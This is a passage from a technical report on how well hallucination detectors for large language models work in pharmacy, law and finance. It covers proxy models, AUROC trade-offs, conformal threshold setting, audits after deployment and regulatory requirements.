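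Two other medical studies count against Cui and colleagues' premise that small models are better calibrated. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers, and found smaller models such as GPT-4o-mini more overconfident than larger ones despite their lower accuracy. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that calibration improved with size within OpenAI's GPT-5 series. However, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, so more accurate models were not always better calibrated. A small model's scores may therefore rank medical answers usefully even when their values are poorly calibrated.

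A further problem in diagnosis is that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", as the subtitle of *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) puts it. A pre-test probability is the chance that a patient has a disease before the test result comes back. The probability that a model writes "pneumonia" next also depends on phrasing and on the model's training data. Testoni and Calixto point out that this work covers only a few models, which are now outdated.

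LLMs also seldom recognise when a patient's record doesn't support a firm diagnosis. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested this on MIMIC, a collection of hospital records. The best off-the-shelf model recognised diagnostic uncertainty with 5.7% accuracy, while models fine-tuned for the task reached 59% to 66%. This failure is different from hallucination, but it affects distillation because a target that rarely expresses such doubt gives the proxy few examples to learn from.

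#### What a neuron-level study measured

Access to a model's internals should make detection easier. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained a linear classifier on the activity of one layer at about the point where the model begins its answer. They used three medical models and one general one, each on about 21,000 questions from four medical question sets. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.86.

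These results pool question sets with very different error rates. Meditron, one of the medical models, got 74% of the MedQA-USMLE exam questions wrong but only 5% of those in the artificial part of PubMedQA, a set built from research abstracts. A detector could therefore score well just by identifying each question's set. The third column below gives the AUROC of a detector that scores each question by its set's error rate, calculated for this report from the counts that Vankadaru and colleagues published.

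| Model | Classifier, all questions | Knowing only the question set | Classifier, within MedQA-USMLE | Token entropy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

For Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the classifier predicts errors barely better than knowing which question set a question came from, and within the exam questions it is not far above chance. It clearly detects errors within that exam only for the general-purpose Llama.

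The last column is more worrying for DisAAD, which also relies on output scores. An AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tend to have higher entropy than wrong ones, so a hospital that flagged high-entropy answers would tend to flag right answers and miss wrong ones. The mixture of question sets may explain this too, if the models are more accurate on PubMedQA but spread their probability over more wordings there. Without labelled answers, a hospital could not discover that its score was reversed.

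Vankadaru and colleagues also report their classifier's precision at fixed catch rates, which can be used to calculate its false alarm rate. For Llama-3.1, which got 21% of the questions wrong, catching half the errors means flagging about 9% of the correct answers, and catching 90% means flagging about 33%. These results were measured on a detector with labels and access to the model's internals, neither of which DisAAD has.

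The classifier also transferred badly to a new dataset. When the researchers trained it on the expert-labelled part of PubMedQA and tested it on MedQA-USMLE, its AUROC was 0.49 for all three medical models and 0.54 for Llama. Both datasets are medical, so a similar subject does not ensure that the classifier will transfer. DisAAD learns differently, but nobody has tested how well it works after such a change of dataset.

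Changing the neurons that best predicted hallucinations didn't reliably make the answers more accurate. A flagged answer therefore still has to be corrected, either by a person or from a trustworthy source.

#### Images and guidelines

*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images. A detector that reads hidden states had an AUROC above 0.79 on all five models, while semantic entropy and a related method averaged 0.48 to 0.49. The researchers expect the hidden-state detector to be acceptably precise when it catches 80% of hallucinations. But under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.79 would flag about 38% of correct answers at that setting, which a busy clinic might not accept.

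Checking answers against a source introduces its own errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an expert audit of 606 flags on answers about European heart guidelines. Of these, 284 (47%) marked true hallucinations, 235 were mistakes by the verifier, and the rest came from differences between sources or between versions of a guideline.

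Most of the hallucinations the experts confirmed were small departures from the correct text. Of 59 distinct cases, 42% involved a wrong numeric threshold and 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation, while 10% involved a fabricated attribution. The methotrexate error is similar because one word makes a plausible reply dangerous. DisAAD is poorly suited to detecting such errors because its score at the decisive word doesn't depend on which word the target wrote. But the audit covered only flagged answers, so it can't show how many errors the verifier missed or whether they were of a different kind.

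### Law and finance

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury case against an airline, two lawyers submitted a brief in 2023 that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real and trusted its answer that it was. A federal judge in New York fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. The case illustrates the harm a confident false answer can do, but it can't show how often a hallucination detector would miss one, because the lawyers weren't using a detector.

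*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank BNY, provides better measurements. It tested 13 detection methods on four models, including GPT-5.4. Its seven datasets included 200 questions on finance and law and 30 on regulatory filings. In one example from the finance and law set, the right answer is "December 15, 2022" and the hallucinated answer differs only in the year.

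On that set, with GPT-5.4 as the target, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.51, while a score based on token probabilities reached 0.72. The interface returned no alternative tokens, so for this model the score could use only the variation in average token probability across ten answers. Even limited access to a target's probabilities can therefore help detect hallucinated dates and amounts, but customers who receive only text lack that access.

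Pawar and colleagues counted how often all the sampled answers to a question that drew a hallucination were grouped as having the same meaning, which makes semantic entropy zero. The share ranged from 39% on a set of ambiguous questions to 99% on a set of financial summaries that the researchers had filled with similar names and figures.

The 99% probably overstates how consistently the models erred. The researchers grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and two summaries that differ in one figure can have almost identical embeddings. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.49, while a variant that keeps small differences in similarity instead of sorting answers into groups had 0.75 on the same summaries. The answers must therefore have differed in ways that the grouping missed. DisAAD's selection step could miss the same kind of difference.

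Token probabilities helped detect some of these cases but far from all. Depending on the dataset, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations with a single meaning had lower token uncertainty than the median correct answer. Any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag at least half of the correct answers in the comparison. Even a proxy that copied the target perfectly would have this problem.

Accepting more false alarms doesn't always help detect hallucinations. When Pawar and colleagues raised the allowed false-alarm rate from 5% to 15%, the methods caught many more hallucinations on the finance and law questions, but hardly any more on the financial summaries or regulatory filings.

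### Rare and specialised questions

In theory, a proxy should be weakest on rare, specialised questions, because a small model stores fewer facts than a large one and 50 prompts about drugs can't cover every drug a pharmacy stocks.

Testoni and Calixto's results allow a partial test, because five of the eleven specialties they cover rarely appear in medical benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter Llama and for DeepSeek-R1-70B, a much larger model that could stand in for a target.

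| Questions | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-R1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Six common specialties, including cardiology and paediatrics | 52% | 85% |
| Biomedical engineering, laboratory science, clinical psychology, occupational therapy | 65% | 89% |
| Speech-language pathology | 29% | 31% |

In four of the five less common specialties, the small model scored higher than it did in the common ones, and the gap between the two models was smaller. This contradicts the simple version of the claim, but the two groups of questions come from different exams, and those on the less common specialties may just be easier. A common specialty can also include rare facts, such as the dose of a drug that few patients take. On speech-language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. The subject may be unfamiliar to every model, or the questions may be flawed.

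A question's difficulty seems to matter more than how common its specialty is. Models did worst on questions about procedures and operations, and their uncertainty was also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types of question. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, had the highest accuracy on procedures, at about 72%, but its uncertainty scores were worst there. The small Llama was an exception and ranked its own answers best on every type of question.

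The table also suggests why a small proxy may raise too many false alarms. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter proxy flags exactly the questions it would itself answer wrongly, which make up 48% of those in the common specialties. The larger model gets only 15% of all the questions in those specialties wrong, so at least two thirds of the flags are false alarms, even if they catch every one of its errors. A real proxy also reads the target's answer, which may help it do better.

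### Missed errors and wasted checks

One missed methotrexate error can kill a patient, while false alarms do harm as they accumulate. Each takes a pharmacist a minute or two to check, but hundreds of them use up the time available for checking and lead staff to dismiss flags, including correct ones.

The endoscopy researchers argue that it is better to flag a correct response than to miss a hallucination. That is right for any single answer, but it doesn't determine where to set the threshold. In the primary-care example, staff would see about ten flags for every real error. If they skipped half the flags, they would catch seven or eight of the 50 hallucinations instead of 15.

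Errors also differ in how much harm they do. In endoscopy, a mistake about a polyp or the edge of a resection can lead directly to the wrong treatment, while a misnamed anatomical landmark is less immediately dangerous. AUROC weights these errors equally, so a detector that caught every misnamed landmark but missed the mistakes about polyps could have the same score as one that did the reverse.

It is less clear how people treat an answer without a flag. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it, could lead a pharmacist to take the missing flag as approval. Testoni and Calixto don't study how to communicate uncertainty to users. The other detector tests described here compare scores with labels and don't measure how clinicians or lawyers respond.

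In the earlier example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 flags 147 of 500 wrong answers. Suppose a pharmacist would notice 60% of the errors, or 300, without the detector, and catches all 147 flagged errors with it. To do as well as before, the pharmacist must still notice 153 of the 353 unflagged errors, or 43%. If the missing flags make them less careful and they notice fewer than that, more wrong doses reach patients with the detector than without it.

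A hospital would need reliable labels to monitor how many errors its detector misses, and using another LLM to produce them is risky. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* compared six models' judgements of radiology summaries with those of radiologists, and found that their consistency with the experts on hallucinations was only 0.37 to 0.55. The models overlooked real hallucinations and reported others that weren't there. A hospital that relied on such a judge could conclude that its detector misses few errors because the judge missed them too.

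### When the target changes

Cui and colleagues trained their GPT-4 proxy on answers from the June 2023 version. OpenAI has since released many models, including the three that Pawar and colleagues tested. Customers who upgrade, or whose vendor withdraws the old version, have a proxy that imitates a model they no longer use.

*Mycelium* (2026), an overview of hallucination detectors, reports that detectors that read a model's internals are often tied to one architecture, layer or saved version. A proxy avoids part of this problem because its internals stay the same when a vendor updates the target. But what it learned about the target still comes from the old version's answers. No one seems to have published a test of a proxy distilled from one version of a model and applied to the next.

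Results from Pawar and colleagues suggest that a detector's performance can change substantially when the target model changes. One variant of semantic entropy scored 0.75 on financial summaries from GPT-5.4 but 0.47 on those from GPT-4.1-mini. The best type of method also changed. Detectors trained on labelled examples came first on four of seven datasets with GPT-4.1-mini, but methods without such training led or tied for the lead on six of seven with GPT-5.4. A routine update would probably have a smaller effect than a switch between these two models, but a hospital couldn't assume that its old threshold still worked.

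A proxy trained on few examples from the target model may be less affected when the target is updated, because it had most of its performance before distillation. If the proxy mainly measures how difficult a question is for a small model, updating the target barely changes that measurement, but it does change which difficult questions the target gets wrong.

Medical knowledge also changes. In the cardiology audit, 37 of the 606 flags came from mismatched versions of a guideline. If a guideline lowers a blood-pressure threshold after a proxy is trained, the proxy may still assign high probability to the old threshold. It then gives a low score at that point in the answer, whichever number the target outputs, so an outdated recommendation can pass without a flag.

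### Tasks with many steps

Hospitals may also use LLMs as agents, which carry out a task in several steps and call other software. An agent might read a patient's record, look up kidney function, consult a guideline and draft a prescription. A detector would then have to judge the whole sequence.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey with a core of 120 papers, shows that good calibration at each step doesn't guarantee good calibration for the whole task. Suppose a hospital's agent takes ten steps, each with 95% confidence, and each is right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 60% of tasks. If errors always occur together in the same tasks, the figure is 95%, and if no two ever occur in the same task, it is 50%. The confidence scores are equally accurate in all three cases, so the hospital can't use them to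 tell which case applies. In practice, each step builds on earlier ones, so errors are likely to be related.

The survey also includes experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared late. A hospital that checked only the average could miss this overconfidence when the agent writes the prescription.

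Distillation can make this worse, because small errors in a student's confidence compound across steps. If the target is right 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, it completes 35% of ten-step tasks without an error. A proxy whose scores imply 95% at each step would put that figure at 60%. DisAAD has no rule for combining scores across steps and was tested only on single answers.

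Some uncertainty also comes from outside the model. If the laboratory system returns last year's kidney result without a date, the agent may correctly calculate a dose from it and describe that dose clearly. The target and the proxy could both assign high confidence to every word, and the patient could still receive too much of the drug.

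## Precautions and the evidence for each

A hospital can guard against many of these faults in a proxy-based detector, and much of that work comes before training. No one seems to have tested these precautions on DisAAD, so the support for them comes from theory, related experiments and arithmetic.

### Before training

The prompts should come from questions that pharmacists ask, so the hospital can use the pharmacy's query log instead of benchmark questions like those Cui and colleagues used. A random sample of 100 queries would miss some types of question, since a type that makes up 1% of the log has a 37% chance of not appearing. It is safer to group the log by drug and question type and draw from each group. Someone also has to remove patient details, because every prompt goes to the vendor.

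The evidence that the proxy's training questions should match the questions users ask is indirect. A hidden-state classifier trained on one set of medical questions did about as well as guessing on another. Even a well-matched sample can't cover drugs that nobody has asked about yet.

DisAAD's filter can hide how often the target model's answers to the same question disagree. Developers can avoid this by sampling at the temperature the hospital will use and keeping every intelligible answer, including "I don't know" and answers that give only a dose. Cui and Pei prove for linear regression that averaging $k$ teacher responses reduces the noise in proportion to $1/k$. Text answers can't be averaged, but their student language models also did somewhat better with five answers per question than with one.

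A proxy that copies the target more faithfully could be worse at detecting hallucinations, as DisAAD's entropy results suggest. One test is to train one proxy on all the answers and another on the filtered ones, then compare them on labelled answers. Neither training set helps to detect an error that the target repeats every time.

The test questions must be separate from the training prompts, or the proxy may do well only on questions it has already seen. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough, because "usual methotrexate dose" and "how much methotrexate to start with" are the same question. Keeping all questions about certain drugs out of training makes the test stricter. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because developers who adjust the proxy after each result gradually fit it to the test questions.

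Vendors often forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. A small language model that only scores answers may fall under this ban because it is trained to imitate the vendor's product, even though it isn't an obvious competitor. Before collecting any answers, the hospital should check the current terms and get written permission if they are unclear.

### During training

The easiest check is to compare the distilled proxy with the base proxy, which on TruthfulQA had about 90% of the distilled proxy's advantage over chance. Developers should also train a proxy on the same answers with the discriminator's weight $\lambda$ set to zero. If all three proxies do about equally well, the hospital should use the base proxy, because it needs no distillation set, which could be flawed, no discriminator, which could be biased, and no permission from the vendor.

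Distillation gained two or three points in the published tests, a difference that is hard to detect in one hospital's data. If 60 of 1,200 labelled answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.80, the standard error of the AUROC is about three points. Scoring the same answers with every proxy makes the comparison more precise, but the hospital may still be unable to tell whether distillation helped.

A small prediction gap may only mean that the discriminator is weak. To check, developers can train a new classifier, at least as large as the proxy, on fresh answers from both models, then have it pick the target's answer from each of 400 pairs on held-out prompts. A classifier that guesses at random will usually get between 45% and 55% right. A much higher score means that the small gap was misleading. This might well happen, since the discriminators in Ma and colleagues' repeat of GAD averaged 89%.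 Cutting both answers to the same length and repeating the test shows how much the classifier relies on length. The classifier could still be reacting to style rather than facts, so this test can't replace labelled answers.

A single training run can also produce an unusually good proxy by chance. Cui and Pei distilled 1,000 students to predict house prices at each of several levels of teacher noise. Disagreement among the students grew in proportion to the noise for linear regression, and faster for neural networks. Repeat runs of DisAAD should therefore use newly sampled target answers as well as new random seeds. Cui and colleagues report a spread of 2.8 points in their AUROC for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, nearly as much as the 3.0 points gained from distillation, but they don't say what the spread measures. A hospital that trains five proxies and keeps the best one needs new test answers to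 measure how well that proxy performs.

### Setting the threshold

A threshold that worked on a benchmark is not guaranteed to work in a pharmacy. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) shows that accepting answers based on their confidence does not in general limit the share of hallucinations among the accepted answers. The hospital needs its own labelled answers to test the threshold, preferably checked by pharmacists against official drug information, because LLM judges also miss hallucinations.

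Suppose the hospital wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the detector misses fewer than 5% of hallucinations. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching $n$ random hallucinations in a row would be $0.95^n$, which first falls below 0.05 at $n=59$. The hospital therefore needs to test the detector on at least 59 random hallucinations, and 59 is enough only if it catches them all. If 5% of answers are wrong, the hospital would have to label about 1,200 answers on average to find 59 hallucinations, and about 1,450 to have a 95% chance of finding that many.

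The hospital can also use the same 59 to set the threshold, and the claim still holds if it decides in advance to use the lowest score among them. But a single correct answer mislabelled as a hallucination can pull that threshold far down. With more labels, the hospital can tolerate a few misses and make the same claim. The last column below shows roughly what the resulting threshold would do under the earlier bell-curve assumption.

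| Misses allowed | Hallucinations needed | Labelled answers, if 5% are wrong | Correct answers flagged, at an AUROC of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 1,180 | 83% |
| 1 | 93 | 1,860 | 80% |
| 2 | 124 | 2,480 | 78% |
| 3 | 153 | 3,060 | 77% |

Extra labels help only a little, since even an unlimited number would reduce the share of correct answers flagged only to the earlier figure of 68%. A looser limit of 20% needs only about 280 labelled answers, if they include 14 hallucinations and all are caught, but the hospital would have to accept missing up to one error in five.

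An overall limit on the miss rate can also hide a much higher rate for one type of question. In the earlier example, 80 of the target's 500 hallucinations concerned drugs taken weekly. A detector that misses 5% overall misses 25, and if all 25 are about weekly drugs, it misses 31% of that group. Each critical question type therefore needs its own threshold and its own 59 hallucinations. If 40% of answers about weekly drugs are wrong, labelling about 150 of them should yield enough. For a rare type of question that the target usually gets right, the hospital may never collect enough, so a person should check those answers instead.

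### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a more general way to choose a threshold. It comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, and makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For a limit $\alpha$ on the miss rate, the hospital would proceed as follows:

1. Label a random sample of the target's answers and keep the $n$ hallucinations.
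2. Score each of them with the proxy.
3. For each possible threshold, count the number $m$ of hallucinations that score below it.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which $(m+1)/(n+1)\le\alpha$.
5. Flag every future answer that scores at or above that threshold.

The general rule allows any loss that can only shrink as the detector becomes more cautious. With $\lambda$ now standing for the degree of caution, $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ for the average loss on the labelled examples and $B$ for the largest possible loss, it is

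$$\hat\lambda=\inf\left\{\lambda:\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\}$$

For the pharmacy, the loss is 1 when the detector misses a hallucination and 0 when it catches one, which gives the condition in step 4. Adding 1 in that condition counts the next hallucination as a miss.

With 60 hallucinations in the sample and a 5% limit, the threshold can miss two, because the chance of missing the next hallucination is then at most 3/61, or 4.9%. Missing three would put the measured rate at exactly 5%, but the chance of missing the next one could be 4/61, or 6.6%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the loss measured on a finite sample fluctuates, so a threshold that just meets the limit there doesn't control the true risk. With fewer than 19 hallucinations, no threshold can meet a 5% limit, so the method flags everything.

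The guarantee holds only on average over all the labelled samples the hospital might have drawn. With two misses allowed among 60, the chosen threshold has about a 42% chance of a true miss rate above 5%. With more labels, the true miss rate varies less from sample to sample. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested a 10% limit on missed polyp pixels, using 1,000 labelled images of gut polyps. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

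*Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) contrasts this average guarantee with risk-controlling prediction sets, which keep the risk below the limit with a chosen probability. The rule of 59 gives this stronger guarantee. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) compared the two on tumour images, using a risk measure that focuses on the worst cases. Thresholds with only the average guarantee exceeded the limit more often than the permitted one time in five, while those with the stronger guarantee did not.

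### When new questions differ from the labelled ones

Both kinds of guarantee assume exchangeability, which here means that the next hallucination could just as well have been one of the labelled ones. A new clinic, a drug shortage or a software update can break that assumption.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) tested this for hallucination detection in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*. They labelled an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to trivia and mathematics questions, set thresholds for a target catch rate, and then varied the mix of the two subjects across 100 test sets. The catch rate averaged close to the target but varied widely between mixes. A pharmacy's detector could likewise meet its target over a year but fall well short in a month when most questions were unfamiliar.

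The paper's remedy computes a separate threshold for each new question, using only the most similar labelled hallucinations and giving the closest ones the most weight. This kept the catch rate much nearer the target. The paper's proofs cover versions that are given the subject of each labelled example, while the evidence for the similarity-based version is experimental. That version is also likely to work less well on questions about a rare drug, because there would be few similar examples.

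A change in the model can reduce reliability as much as a change in the questions. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tested a method that filters out unsupported claims. When the labelled claims came from GPT-4 and the new ones from the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of true claims could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. Some scoring methods still met the promised level, but they kept much less useful content.

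Changing the settings used to run a model can make a previously set threshold unreliable. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on multiple-choice and classification tasks, changing only the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. They used conformal prediction, which returns a set of candidate answers, here meant to include the right one 90% of the time. On one benchmark, with the models running at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, the sets included the right answer 90.2% of the time when the threshold had been set under the same conditions. With thresholds from other settings, the average was 63.9% and the worst result 50.8%. The effect varied a lot between models and datasets, and in some cases the sets included the right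 answer more often than the 90% target.

These tasks are simpler than free-text answers, but the warning applies to proxies. DisAAD's score comes from raw logits, so the proxy's sampling temperature shouldn't affect it, but quantization could. If IT staff compress the proxy to fit a cheaper graphics card, the hospital should set the threshold again. Doula and Mühlhäuser also test a cautious alternative, which finds a threshold for every expected setting and uses the strictest. For a hallucination detector, the strictest threshold is the lowest, which raises more false alarms. This method also protects only against the settings included when choosing the threshold.

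The hospital also needs to limit the number of flags, since a detector that flags every answer never misses anything. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for systems that must answer a minimum share of questions automatically while keeping the error rate among those answers below a limit. The tests covered 1,024 combinations of conditions in which the mix of questions had changed. A method given the exact change in the mix could certify that both requirements would be met in 583 cases. A practical version that had to estimate the change certified only eight. Neither method violated a requirement it had certified, whereas three methods without the joint guarantee had statistically significant violations in 40, 108 and 662 cases.

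When Liu and colleagues took labelled questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and moved to another based on news articles, the practical method did not certify anything. A hospital may get the same result, which is inconvenient but more useful than a threshold whose guarantee no longer holds.

### Once the detector is in use

The hospital can't find missed hallucinations by checking flagged answers, so it has to audit a random sample of the unflagged ones. The earlier detector with an AUROC of 0.70 left 8,903 of 10,000 answers unflagged, and 353 of those were wrong. An audit of 200 would find about eight errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%, or roughly 180 to 690 missed hallucinations. That is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the detector misses more than 5% of hallucinations. If an audit of 200 found no errors, the hospital could conclude,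 again with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.5% of the unflagged answers were wrong. The checkers shouldn't know which answers the software flagged, so it helps to mix in a few flagged ones.

Vendors change models, and a small audit may take months to show the effect. Sending the target the same list of questions every week, and comparing the answers and their scores with earlier ones, is a faster check. It needs no labels and may reveal an update that the vendor hasn't announced. It can't show whether the detector now misses more hallucinations, so a clear change should prompt a new round of labelling, using the old questions but labelling the new answers.

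#### Adding a different kind of check

A second detector helps most if it misses different hallucinations from the first, and it catches no additional ones if it misses the same ones. Suppose two detectors each catch 46% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 10% of correct answers, as in the bell-curve example with an AUROC of 0.80. If their mistakes are independent, flagging an answer whenever either detector does would catch 71% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 19% of correct answers. Lowering the threshold of one detector until it wrongly flags 19% would catch only 62%.

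Shrivastava and colleagues also combined their undistilled Llama 2 surrogate with other signals. Their results apply more directly to a base proxy than to DisAAD. The table adds these combinations to the earlier figures for GPT-4's average accuracy when uncertain questions are skipped.

| Confidence signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random skipping) | 73.5% |
| GPT-4's stated confidence | 80.5% |
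| Surrogate's probability | 82.1% |
| Stated confidence over five samples | 82.8% |
| Stated confidence and surrogate | 83.4% |
| Stated confidence, surrogate and repeated sampling | 84.6% |

Perfect ranking would reach at most about 96%, so the best combination closes roughly half the gap between random skipping and perfect ranking. Combining one stated confidence with the surrogate did slightly better than asking GPT-4 five times, and it needs only one call to the target. Shrivastava and colleagues seem to have chosen the weight between the two signals by trying values on the same questions, which may slightly inflate the result. But using the surrogate only to break ties also helped, so the finding doesn't depend much on the exact weight.

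Repeated sampling misses errors that the target makes every time. Checking the answer against the drug's official label can catch them. If the label gives the frequency as "once weekly", a comparison can catch "once a day" even if the proxy assigns the wrong word a high probability or its score doesn't respond to the error. The check fails if the software retrieves an outdated document or the checker misreads it, and such mistakes accounted for a large share of the flags in the cardiology audit. For doses, a plain table of permitted drugs, amounts and frequencies may be better still, since it involves no language model.

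#### Keeping a person in the loop

A pharmacist should check every answer where one missed error can kill, whether or not the software flags it. This can be practical if there are few such answers. In the running example, 200 of 10,000 answers concern weekly drugs, and checking them at two minutes each takes less than seven hours. People may read a missing flag as approval, so the screen should avoid words such as "verified" for unflagged answers. Tired or hurried staff overlook errors, so the hospital could occasionally insert known wrong answers to measure how many they catch.

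### Official requirements

The EU AI Act makes some of these precautions compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 9 requires providers to test a system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with suitable training and authority. Whether a pharmacy's LLM counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. It does, for example, if it is a medical device that needs independent assessment.

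These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024) lists confabulation among the risks of generative AI. It advises organisations not to extrapolate a system's performance from narrow or anecdotal tests, and to verify the sources and citations in the system's output before and during use. Three benchmarks of short questions would be a narrow basis for trusting a detector in a pharmacy.

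The US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator (2021) jointly recommended similar precautions in *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a set of ten guiding principles. These include using test data that are independent of the training data, testing under clinically relevant conditions, and monitoring after deployment. The regulators also ask developers to consider how well the person and the software perform together, which AUROC doesn't measure. These principles, the NIST profile and the AI Act don't set a maximum miss rate for hallucinations, so the developer or the hospital has to choose one and justify it.
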